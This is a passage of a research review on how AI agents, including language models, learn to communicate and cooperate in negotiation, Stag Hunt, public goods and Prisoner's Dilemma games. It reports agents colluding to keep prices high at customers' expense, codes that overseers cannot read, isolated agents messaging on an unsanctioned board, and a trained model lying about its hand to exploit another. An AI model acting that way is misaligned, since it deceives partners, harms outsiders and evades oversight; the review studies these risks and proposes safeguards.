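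Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) challenged the general conclusion in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. They could not reproduce Cao's results, and argued that communication emerges in the negotiation game only if both agents benefit from it. An agent in that game can do worse by revealing what it values. If it says it wants only cherries, the other agent may offer it one cherry and nothing else. Competing agents did learn to communicate after a slight change to the rules.

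To study conflict more systematically, the researchers used a game on a circle. The sender sees its own target, and the receiver's target lies a fixed angle away. The receiver chooses a point, and each agent wants it to be as close as possible to its own target. At 0°, the agents have the same target. At 180°, any gain for one agent is an equal loss for the other.

If the receiver knows nothing, its choice is on average 90° from each target. If its choices are on average closer than 90° to both targets, the agents have communicated to their mutual benefit. If the sender does better but the receiver does worse than it would without messages, the sender has manipulated it. Checking only whether messages change the receiver's behaviour would not distinguish these two cases.

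Noukhovitch and colleagues trained agents at seven levels of conflict from 0° to 180°, using standard learning methods. Communication declined as conflict increased, and it failed at 120°. A likely explanation is that a fully informed receiver goes to its own target, which is away from the sender's target by the full angle of conflict. Saying nothing would leave the sender 90° from its target, so informing the receiver fully helps the sender at 60° but hurts it at 120°.

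Cheap talk fails at 120° even though a good compromise exists. The midpoint between the two targets would leave each agent only 60° from its target. But a receiver that knows the midpoint also knows its own target, and nothing commits it to choosing the midpoint. A binding agreement could therefore help at levels of conflict where cheap talk fails.

The success at lower levels is harder to explain with the Crawford–Sobel model. Each interval can be longer than the one below it on a line, but this pattern can't continue all the way round a circle, because the last interval is next to the first. The agents may instead have used a code that kept changing, like the one Calvano and colleagues observed.

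### Language models that already share words

Language models don't have to invent a code, and this may change the result. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) tested pairs of models that divided resources, either after several turns of cheap talk or without any communication. Joint efficiency, a measure of how well the pair did together, rose at every level of compatibility between their goals:

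| Goals | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Competitive | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Mixed | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| Fully compatible | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Talk made the largest relative difference under competition, which seems to contradict the findings from the circle game. But even competitive pairs shared an interest in keeping their total requests within the supply, because the round failed otherwise. They managed this in 69.5% of rounds with talk, compared with only 21.8% without it. Finding the best division was harder, and they did so in only 33.0% of rounds even with talk.

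This could change if the models kept training on their own rewards. They could learn that false claims about their needs get them a larger share, and their partners could learn to discount such claims. The cheap-talk model predicts that some messages would remain useful if the conflict were small enough.

### People outside the conversation

So far, success has meant that the agents communicating with each other did well. Dafoe and colleagues warn that better cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating group. They distinguish exclusion, which harms outsiders because they are not part of the group, from collusion, which undermines competition that benefits society.

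Suppose the players in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma are two sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. If both cooperate, each gains 1 compared with a price war, but their customers lose 3 in total, so the overall result is a loss of 1. A training reward that counts only the sellers' profits will favour this outcome, and a test that counts only those profits will score it as a success.

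Removing the channel may not prevent collusion. Calvano and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms earned more than ordinary competition would allow, which amounts to collusion. Agents can also turn other actions into messages. Cao's prosocial agents did better with only the proposal channel than agents with no channel when they always got the full ten turns, apparently because they learned to signal through their proposals. Designers may also not know which channels exist. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

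A code that outsiders can't read makes exclusion and collusion harder to detect. In the one community where Cao's agents learned to use cheap talk, different pairs used the symbols differently, even though every pair included the same agent. An overseer who had learned one pair's code would have misread the others. The literal meanings in Calvano's simulations suggest a partial remedy. A designer could include some receivers who take messages at face value, or slightly penalize departures from ordinary meanings. This would make messages easier to read but wouldn't make the agents treat outsiders any better, since two sellers can fix prices in plain English.

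A more direct safeguard is to put the outsiders into the environment and measure their payoffs with the channel open and closed. The designer could also subtract some of the outsiders' losses from the agents' rewards. In the example above, if each seller bore a third of the customers' loss, that loss of 1 would cancel the 1 it gains from keeping prices high.

### When to open the channel

There is good reason to open a channel at the start of training when agents' interests largely agree. Cao's prosocial agents developed a useful code under these conditions, and so did Calvano's unbiased sender, even though its messages were uninformative at first. Noukhovitch's results extend the case to agents whose interests moderately conflict. The gain may still be small if agents can do well without communicating.

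When interests conflict more strongly, the type of channel seems to matter more than its timing. Visible binding proposals helped Cao's selfish agents from the start, while cheap talk did not. Extra capacity would probably not have changed this. In the cheap-talk model with a bias of 0.1, two symbols can carry everything the best equilibrium allows, so 100 symbols would add nothing. With no bias, however, doubling the number of symbols cuts the receiver's average squared error to a quarter. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) covers limited bandwidth, and *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) covers late messages in cooperative teams. When interests conflict, economic theory suggests that several rounds of talk, or even a channel that occasionally garbles messages, can sometimes leave both sides better off.

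A designer might do better by opening the channel under a shared reward and introducing conflict later. The agents would then begin the harder task with a working code. At a bias of 0.1, they could not keep a precise code in equilibrium, but they might reduce it to "low" and "high" instead of having to develop one from babbling. But a receiver that has learned to trust every message would be easy to exploit at first, and might respond by ignoring all messages.

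Opening the channel late could also help. Agents that first play without communicating have to watch what their co-players do, so they may be better at noticing when words and actions differ. But by the time it opens, they may also have settled on mutual defection and have no habit of listening.

None of the experiments in this section compares these orders. Calvano and colleagues varied the starting code, but reported the results only for agents with no conflict of interest, where it made little difference. The typical run reached 98.6% of the possible gain from a babbling start and 99.5% from an honest one. For conflicting interests, they proved that a sender with a large enough bias will not settle on any equilibrium, babbling included, whatever code it starts with. The proof does not show how much the starting code affects what the changing messages convey.

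In a fair test, researchers would give three groups of agents the same amount of training and the same final level of conflict. The first group would have the channel and the final rewards from the start. The second would also have the channel from the start but would begin with a shared reward. The third would have the final rewards from the start but get the channel only halfway through. The researchers would then pair the agents with held-out partners, including some that lie, and check whether both honest parties do better than they would without communicating.

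Leaving out the communication channel is easiest to justify when the agents' joint gain comes mostly from outsiders' losses, as with the two sellers. The designer would still have to check whether the agents had found another way to coordinate, for example by testing whether prices fall when neither seller can see what the other charges.

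## A sequence of games and a one-word channel for language models

A language model can go through a curriculum without any change to its weights if each stage produces written advice for the next. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested such a curriculum and a simpler intervention, a channel for broadcasting one word. The channel helped models coordinate in a Stag Hunt, while the curriculum lowered their payoffs in a social dilemma. But some of the reported figures don't fit the rules of the games, which limits what the comparisons can show.

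### The final game and the lessons before it

Each group consisted of four open models from 2024: Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. Each model was prompted to maximise its own score. The experiment measured how well they did in a ten-round public goods game with punishment.

In every round, each player receives 20 tokens and secretly decides how many to put into a common pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four players. Each contributed token therefore returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group's total rises by 0.6. After seeing the contributions, players can spend tokens to punish one another. Each token spent takes three from the target, so the group loses four.

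These rules limit what the players can earn. Let *c* be the average share of their tokens that they contribute, and *L* the average number of tokens a player loses through punishment, counting both what it spends and what others take from it. Over ten rounds, the average payoff is

200 + 120*c* − *L*.

Each player gets 200 if no one contributes or punishes, and 320 if everyone contributes everything and no one punishes. The average can fall below 200 only if players punish.

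Madmoun and Lahlou compared four conditions. The control group played only this final game. In the direct precursor condition, the models first played a short public goods game without punishment. In the full curriculum, they played a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma and a four-player version, each for three rounds, then the short public goods game and the final game. The scrambled curriculum used the same four games in random order.

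After each preparatory game, Claude Opus 4.1, a more advanced model made by Anthropic, analysed the logs and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences. The software added each lesson to the players' later prompts, so the lessons accumulated, but nothing else carried over from one game to the next.

| Condition | Average payoff | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Control | 211.7 | 22.7 |
| Direct precursor | 199.0 | 52.8 |
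| Scrambled curriculum | 182.0 | 39.8 |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 | 40.1 |

Each condition had 30 trials, except the full curriculum, which had 29. Models that went through the full curriculum earned 27.4% less than the control group. This difference is nearly seven times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The control and direct precursor groups differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

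### Order or number of lessons

The full and scrambled curricula contained the same games, but their results differ by about 2.7 standard errors. This difference may reflect missed lessons as well as the order of the lessons. In one scrambled trial that Madmoun and Lahlou quote, the final game, the one that counted, came third of the four. If the software shuffled all four games, many groups played that game before they had received all three lessons.

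If the final game was equally likely to come in any position, a quarter of the scrambled groups would have played it with no lessons, like the control group, and the average group would have had 1.5 lessons instead of three. Three lessons lowered the payoff by 58.1 tokens, so 1.5 should lower it by about 29 if every lesson has the same effect. The scrambled groups should then have averaged 182.7 tokens, and they actually averaged 182.0. The same calculation gives 192.3 for the direct precursor groups, which had one lesson, within one standard error of their actual result.

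The number of lessons alone could therefore explain the whole pattern. Order may still matter, especially since Opus saw the earlier lessons when it wrote each new one. A proper test of order would shuffle the preparatory games and keep the final game last.

### The same games with neutral lessons

To find out whether the games or the lessons had hurt performance, Madmoun and Lahlou repeated the full sequence with generic advice such as "Consider your options carefully". Models given this advice averaged 251.1 tokens, 63.5% more than those given lessons from Opus. Because the sequence of games was the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the lessons' content. It is the study's strongest evidence that bad advice can make models worse off.

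It does not show that playing the earlier games was harmless or useful in itself. With neutral lessons, nothing from those games reached the final one, so this condition was effectively the control with a few generic sentences added. The payoffs should have been roughly the same, but the models earned 39.4 tokens more than the control group. The extra sentences alone may have changed their play. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from earlier experiments that adding information to the prompt can relatively easily influence how models play economic games.

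Something else may also have changed between batches of runs. In a separate experiment on communication, groups with no lessons and no channel averaged 184.4 tokens, 27.3 fewer than the control group, in what should have been the same game. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the full and scrambled curricula. The advantage of neutral lessons over those from Opus is much larger, at 97.5 tokens, so a change between batches is less likely to explain all of it. Madmoun and Lahlou don't report a standard deviation for the neutral condition.

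The reported cooperation rate of 0.0% with both kinds of lesson is also puzzling. The models with neutral lessons earned 251.1 on average, but they could have earned at most 200 if nobody had contributed. They must have contributed at least 43% of their tokens, and more if they punished one another. The rate may describe only the last round, when models in all conditions often stopped contributing, or it may count only players who gave everything. Without separate figures for contributions and punishment, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

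### Learned pessimism

Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the curriculum's failure mainly to what they call learned pessimism. The models applied the lesson that cooperation fails in very short games to a longer game, where cooperation had a better chance. For example, a DeepSeek agent decided to contribute nothing in the first round of the final game because the lesson from the four-player Prisoner's Dilemma led it to expect mutual defection.

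The researchers sorted the models' written reasoning into three types:

| Type of reasoning | Lessons from Opus | Neutral lessons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned pessimism | 62% | under 5% |
| Rigid use of a simple rule | 18% | 12% |
| Generic, textbook reasoning | 20% | 83% |

The coding scheme has no category for sound reasoning, because all three types are supposed to be failures and together they cover every coded passage. Most passages from the models with neutral lessons were coded as generic, although these models earned the most. The coding therefore shows that the lessons entered the models' reasoning, but it is a poor measure of how well they reasoned. The drop in payoffs when only the lessons changed is better evidence that the lessons affected behaviour.

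The lessons the models received were also more pessimistic than the play they described. In one trial, both players in the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated until the last round, when both defected. Mutual cooperation pays 3 points a round and mutual defection pays 1, so each player earned 7 points, compared with 3 if both had defected throughout. Opus nevertheless suggested that future players either cooperate unconditionally or defect from the start. The four-player game in the same trial also began with full cooperation, but Opus called defection from the first round the dominant strategy.

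Pessimism about others' contributions can't alone explain an average payoff of 153.6, because if every player keeps its tokens, each gets 200. Players in the full curriculum must have lost at least 46.4 tokens on average through punishment, and more if they contributed anything.

The instructions to Opus may have encouraged this. They included three sample lessons, among them one to retaliate immediately against defection and another to punish the lowest contributor. In a direct precursor trial, a DeepSeek agent wanted to punish a player who had contributed 10 tokens when others had given 12 to 15. It cited earlier lessons about the importance of immediate punishment, although its only earlier game had no punishment phase.

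Such advice may be particularly unhelpful for language models. In the working paper *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the same public goods game with Qwen models of different sizes. Punishment increases cooperation in human groups, but it didn't among the models, which directed some of it at contributors. Contributions generally stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, whereas people's contributions usually fall. The models didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it, unlike many of the models in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment. Model size may explain the difference, since Teo's largest model had 32 billion parameters and the smallest in Madmoun and Lahlou's groups had 70 billion.

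The curriculum seems to have changed the models' disposition more than their cooperative skill. The control group used the same models without lessons and kept contributing more. Since no weights changed, removing the lessons from the prompt should restore the original behaviour.

### One word in the Stag Hunt

The four-player Stag Hunt is a harder coordination problem than the two-player version. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get nothing, while a hare hunter always gets 3. Hunting stag therefore has the higher expected score only if the chance that all three others do the same is above 30%. If the three decide independently, each must hunt stag with a probability of at least 67%.

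Madmoun and Lahlou report that cooperation in groups of four different models rose from 0% to 96.7% when each player could broadcast one word before choosing. The models soon settled on "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. As in the two-player game, all the hunters gain if the word is true.

Groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, already cooperated 52.2% of the time without the channel, and always did with it. Their average payoff over three rounds rose from 17.9 (standard deviation 11.8) to 30, with every member earning exactly 30. *Communication Enhances LLMs’ Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) likewise reports that messages before play make models' strategic behaviour more stable.

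The prompt that introduced the channel also told models to send a message that would help them coordinate with the others, and asked which word would convince the others to do so. This suggestion to coordinate might have helped even if nobody received the words. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give models the same instructions but not deliver their messages.

The exact size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the abstract of the March 2026 version, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) report a cooperation rate of 48.3% with the channel, half the figure in the full paper. Both figures could come from the same 29 successes, out of 60 attempts in the abstract and 30 in the full paper, so the only difference may be what counts as an attempt.

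*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up with one of the same researchers, found that coordination was still high but less consistent. It used the same four model families and payoffs, but with five rounds and less randomness in the models' output. All four players hunted stag in 77% of rounds, and individual players chose stag 89% of the time. The experiment had no condition without messages, so it tests how reliable coordination is with the channel rather than how much the channel adds.

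### Hidden messages and a player that lies

El Mir and colleagues also arranged the players in a ring and showed each only its two neighbours' words. When the prompt explained this, the whole group hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the players, the whole group hunted stag in every round. The missing information alone can't explain the failure, because the successful groups lacked it too.

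El Mir and colleagues think that awareness of hidden messages made the models worry about players they couldn't hear. However, the prompt that explained the restriction also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and a question about whether it was safe to cooperate. The version without the explanation also left out the number of players and hid the past moves of players who weren't neighbours. Even when everyone could see every word, there was full cooperation in 70% of rounds if the prompt stated this, compared with 100% if it left out both the statement and the number of players. Much of the effect may therefore come from wording that encouraged or discouraged suspicion.

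In another test, the researchers replaced one player with a script that always announced "stag" but hunted hare. This made group success impossible, so the 0% success rate is not evidence about the models. The other players chose stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare permanently in most trials, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying for stag. The models that tended to give up averaged 2.42 points a round, compared with 0.45 for those that persisted.

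Qwen and Llama were too willing to cooperate with a player that had already lied, but the liar gained nothing, because hunting hare earns 3 points whatever the others do. The test therefore measures vulnerability to sabotage rather than exploitability.

### Talk in the public goods game

Madmoun and Lahlou also added the channel to the public goods game, without a curriculum. They used the original multiplier of 1.6 and a higher one of 4.0. The last column of the table shows what the payoff over ten rounds would be at each reported contribution rate if nobody punished.

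| Multiplier | Channel | Contribution rate | Reported payoff | Payoff without punishment |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 | 257.6 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 | 285.2 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 | 530.0 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 | 800.0 |

At 1.6, talk raised contributions but appeared to cut payoffs by almost a third. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the lower payoffs to the exploitation and punishment of models that signalled cooperation. Exploitation can't have lowered the average payoff at a given contribution rate, because it only moves tokens between players. If all the games lasted ten rounds, punishment must have cost each player about 158 tokens with talk and 73 without it.

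But the games with talk may have been shorter. At a multiplier of 4.0, full contribution pays 80 tokens a round, so the reported 480.0 is exactly what players would earn in six rounds. The games without talk must have lasted longer, because at the reported contribution rates, players could have earned at most 155 tokens in six rounds with a multiplier of 1.6, and 318 with a multiplier of 4.0.

If the games with talk at 1.6 also lasted six rounds, the average payoff per round rose from 18.4 to 21.3. Talk would then have made players better off, and punishment would have reduced payoffs by about 7.3 tokens a round with or without talk. The shorter length is only an inference, since Madmoun and Lahlou describe the game as lasting ten rounds, but it fits the figures well enough to cast doubt on the claim that talk lowered welfare. If the games with talk were shorter, talk at 4.0 also helped far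 more than the small rise in total payoff suggests, raising the average per round from about 46 to 80.

The higher multiplier also removes the dilemma. Each contributed token returns one token to every player, including its contributor, so no one loses by contributing. Models without the channel nevertheless contributed only 55%. In a further test at this multiplier, a group of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview) had a cooperation rate of 0% without talk and 100% with it. Yadav and colleagues similarly found that models withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves. A word from each player can overcome this kind of failure to cooperate, but at a multiplier of 1.6, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player still gains by defecting.

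Stronger mechanisms may be more useful when contributing requires a sacrifice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms across four social dilemmas: repeated play, reputation, mediators that can choose on a player's behalf, and contracts with payments that depend on the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best with capable models. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when co-players changed, which is a reason to test any curriculum with new partners.

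### Starting with coordination games

Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that their curriculum started with games that favour defection, and that they did not test one that starts with coordination games or uses lessons written by people. Their results are therefore evidence against one sequence and one way of writing lessons, but they don't rule out that another curriculum of games could teach language models to cooperate.

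The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma was supposed to teach reciprocity, but three rounds with a known end give players little reason to reciprocate. With these payoffs, if each player cooperates until the other defects, neither has a reason to defect as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. A better sequence might begin with the Stag Hunt and its one-word channel, continue with a Prisoner's Dilemma of uncertain length, and then introduce the public goods game. The first lesson could then describe successful cooperation and the conditions that made it possible.

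The researchers could test whether order matters by giving every group the same lessons in a different order before the same final game. They could test the effect of the games themselves by having Opus write new lessons for each sequence. In both experiments, they should report contributions, punishment and the number of rounds separately.

Optimistic lessons could also make models easier to exploit, so some of the final groups should include a player that always keeps its tokens.

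## Training language models on social dilemmas by reinforcement learning

Unlike lessons written into the prompt, behavior that a language model learns by reinforcement persists when the prompt changes. Because developers have already trained them to be helpful, language models start with habits that the small networks in most of the earlier experiments lacked. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether those habits survive when each model learns from its own score.

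### Three repeated games

The researchers used three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other player. They left out the game's name and called the actions A and B so that a model couldn't repeat text about the game from its training data.

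In the second, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each agent values each kind of item at 1 or 10 points apiece. Both agents can see all the values, which always differ between them for at least one kind. Each agent states how many of each item it wants. If their combined claims exceed the supply, the software divides the items in proportion to the claims.

The third, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and messages. Each agent receives a different hand of rock, paper or scissors, which the other can't see. The agents split ten coins, each worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both claim coins at the same time. Both hands and both claims become public after the round, so each agent can see whether the other lied.

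The pair does best if the agent with the winning hand takes all the coins. Each agent then averages 50 points a round as the hands change. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. An agent that claims all ten coins with a losing hand therefore gains 5 points and lowers its co-player's score by 50.

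### The slide into greed

Piche and colleagues first used standard multi-agent GRPO on small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model plays many games against itself, and training makes it more likely to repeat choices that led to above-average scores. Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models' scores started above the score for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly scored better than greedy play before settling into it, while the Llama and Gemma models became greedy right away.

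In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents still told each other the truth about their hands, then claimed every coin. They probably stayed honest because their co-player would claim all the coins whatever it heard, so lying gained them nothing.

Small networks also become greedy, probably because greed earns reward before either side has learned to retaliate. Piche's models harmed co-players without being rewarded for the harm, much as models that learned to win over audiences lied without being rewarded for lying.

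### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

To prevent the slide, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that some of them had helped develop for small networks. It changes how much credit each action gets.

An agent's advantage in a round measures how much better it did from that round onwards than it did on average in comparable games. Call it *A*ₜ for the learner in round *t*, and *B*ₜ for its co-player. Ordinary training gives the learner's action a credit of *A*ₜ, so the action becomes more likely if *A*ₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment gives it a credit of

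*C*ₜ = *A*ₜ + *βγB*ₜ(*γA*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is the learner's record so far in the game. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1, so recent rounds count for more. *B*ₜ shows whether the co-player did better or worse than usual after the learner's action. The constant *β* scales the whole added term, so setting *β* to 0 gives ordinary training.

The researchers set *β* to 0.5 and *γ* to 0.9 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the learner cooperates in the second round, so its advantage is −1 and its co-player's is 3. If the learner's advantage in the first round was 2, the bracket is 1.8 and the credit is −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 1.8, or 1.43, so training encourages cooperation. If its first-round advantage was −2, the credit is −3.43 and training discourages cooperation more strongly than usual. If the learner defects instead, the advantages are 1 and −3, and the credit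 is −1.43 after a first-round advantage of 2 and 3.43 after one of −2. Training therefore pushes the learner towards reciprocity, even though no rule mentions it.

The formula measures how well the learner has done but not why, so a run of losing hands could count as bad treatment. Piche and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same random seed for every game in a group. The agents in a group then receive the same hands, so comparing their scores shows the effect of their choices rather than their luck.

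A large *β* creates a different problem. Two negative advantages multiply to a positive number, so agents can increase the extra credit by doing badly themselves. The researchers therefore chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed.

The learner also played half its training games against earlier versions of itself. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed one component at a time, as average points per round over three training runs:

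| Training | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparison by shared seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the extra credit (*β* = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The extra credit was the only thing that mattered in every game. Without it, agents did not learn to cooperate by playing against earlier versions of themselves, although a mixed pool of co-players was enough to produce cooperation in Weis's experiments. One likely reason is that Weis's pool contained strategies that rewarded cooperation from the start, whereas an agent's past versions may all be greedy.

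The method requires access to both agents' rewards during training, which a company would rarely have if the co-player belonged to someone else. Once trained, the agent needs only its own observations.

### Cooperation with conditions

For the main comparison, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, eight times on each game. They also trained cooperators for Trust-and-Split by rewarding each agent with the sum of both scores. The table gives the average score per round of the agent named on the left:

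| Agent | With its own kind | With a cooperator | With a greedy agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Greedy (own score) | 27.5 | 50.6 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator (summed scores) | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |

The cooperators nearly reached the maximum with each other but lost badly to greedy agents, a weakness of summed rewards expected from the Prisoner's Dilemma arithmetic. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost only about a point to greedy play and earned much more with each other. They also took somewhat more than their share when playing the cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1.

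Two of the eight training runs behind the 41.6 average ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, or over 90% of the maximum. In Split No-Comm, agents scored 109.8 with agents of the same kind, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for greedy agents.

An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the splitting games, even though the instructions specified which claims counted as cooperation. Training may therefore have added some skill as well as an inclination to reciprocate.

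### A learner that looks for weaknesses

Piche and colleagues tested exploitability by freezing one agent and training another against it. Many tests use a fixed exploiter, but a trained one can search for whatever works. They first froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, and set it to reason only briefly. They trained the much smaller Qwen model against it by ordinary reinforcement learning, with Qwen's own score as the reward.

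After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the learner began to gain at the expense of the larger model, GPT-OSS. In some games it held scissors against rock, asserted that scissors beat rock, and told GPT-OSS to claim fewer coins. GPT-OSS accepted this. In the example the researchers examined, GPT-OSS reasoned about the arithmetic and didn't consider that the learner might be lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, gave a similar result.

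When the frozen agent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner found no way to get ahead and learned to cooperate. This is because the learner gains 5 points by claiming all the coins with a losing hand, but loses 50 if the frozen agent retaliates by doing the same in its next losing round.

The comparison favours Advantage Alignment, because its agents had practised the game at length and GPT-OSS had not, and it covers only one kind of learner. It still shows that a general model's size gave it little protection against a small opponent trained specifically to beat it.

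It is uncertain whether the method works for other models. The researchers tried it on Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The two failed Qwen runs in Trust-and-Split had similar trouble with the required format, so part of the unreliability may come from unstable training rather than from the game.

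Opponent shaping doesn't always lead to cooperation. Piche and colleagues mention ShapeLLM, an earlier method in which language-model agents learned to steer co-players into outcomes the agents could exploit.

### Rewarding moral choices

Advantage Alignment keeps the game's rewards and changes how the agent learns from them. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, instead kept a standard learning method and replaced the reward with one based on a moral theory. They used deontological ethics, where an act's rightness depends on whether it follows a rule, and utilitarianism, where it depends on the total welfare the act produces.

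Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. The researchers compared four rewards:

| Name | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Game | The agent's own payoff |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the co-player cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' payoffs added together |
| Game + deontological | The agent's own payoff, with the same penalty of 3 |

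These rewards encourage different kinds of cooperation. Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating raises the total by 2 whatever the co-player does, so an agent should always cooperate. The deontological reward protects only cooperators and doesn't depend on how the agent treats anyone else. Under the combined reward, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting if the co-player cooperated last time, and defecting earns 1 point more if it didn't. An agent that follows this reward round by round will play tit-for-tat.

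Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, for 1,000 episodes with each reward. The co-player was either a scripted tit-for-tat player or another learning model. The prompt contained the payoffs and each player's last move.

The model learned the behavior each reward encouraged. With the deontological reward, it almost never defected against a cooperator, and in training it came to prefer cooperation in general. With the utilitarian reward, it converged on mutual cooperation with the tit-for-tat player. With the combined reward, it cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against cooperators.

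With the game reward, the model learned to defect, even against tit-for-tat. A selfish player would do better to cooperate with tit-for-tat, since steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and constant defection earns 1 in the long run. The training apparently rewarded each answer with the payoff from that round alone, and within a single round defecting always scores one point more. This baseline therefore shows what a model learns when it is trained only on its own immediate payoff. Piche's agents are better evidence about selfish learning over a whole game, because their training also counted later rounds.

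Supervised fine-tuning can also instil such preferences. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a purely selfish player and a morally motivated one would each choose in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate one or the other. The model doesn't have to discover cooperation by trial and error, though the designer must supply the right answers.

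Either approach can produce an agent that is too trusting. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes, citing earlier research, that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but also make models easier for selfish agents to exploit. In Tennant's experiment, this risk applies most to the utilitarian model, which learned to cooperate whatever the other player did.

### Selfish first, moral second

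Tennant and colleagues also trained some models in two stages, with the game reward for the first 500 episodes and a moral reward for the last 500. They wanted to know whether a model could unlearn selfish play, which would matter for correcting existing agents.

The models cooperated more after the switch, but less than models trained on a moral reward throughout. The researchers describe the two groups as playing similarly in later tests, although they also report that the models trained only on a moral reward came closer to that reward's ideal.

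This is a curriculum of rewards, but the experiment can't show whether the order mattered. The two-stage models had only half as many episodes with the moral reward, which may be the whole reason they cooperated less. A group trained only on 500 moral episodes would show whether the selfish stage had a lasting harmful effect. Another group, trained for 1,000 episodes with the two rewards mixed at random, would get the same amount of each reward as the two-stage models, but not in the same order.

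Piche's study doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of exposure either, because each agent trained on only one game. To test the effect of order, researchers could train three groups of agents on equal amounts of the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Split No-Comm. One group would move from common interests towards conflict, one would go the other way, and one would get a random mixture. All three would need the same short final stage so that they aren't tested just after different games. Trust-and-Split could then be the unfamiliar test game.

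### One button in five games

Tennant and colleagues tested whether training on the Prisoner's Dilemma alone transferred to other games. The trained models played four other games against a co-player that chose at random. The action labels were changed from "action1" and "action2" to "action3" and "action4" so that the models couldn't rely on the exact words from training. A model that cooperates out of habit would do poorly in one of these games, Defective Coordination, because both players do best if both "defect".

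Its payoffs, and those of the other games, give the following combined scores. The last column shows how much of the best combined score a player would average by always cooperating with a random co-player:

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Always cooperating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 83% |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 69% |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 90% |
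| Concert game | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 13% |

The utilitarian model did better in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, worse in the three coordination games, and especially badly in Defective Coordination. This is the pattern in the last column, and the model did cooperate almost all the time. It had learned to choose one action, which happened to maximise the total payoff in the training game. A model that had acquired the utilitarian aim would have changed its choice to suit the payoffs of each game.

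The deontological model seems to have transferred better. In all of the games, it almost never defected against a co-player that had just cooperated, and it mostly defected after a defection. But its rule depends only on the co-player's last move, so the model can follow it in a new game without understanding the payoffs. The rule can also lead to a poor result. In Defective Coordination, a deontological agent that meets a cooperator will cooperate, and each will get 1 point when they could have had 4.

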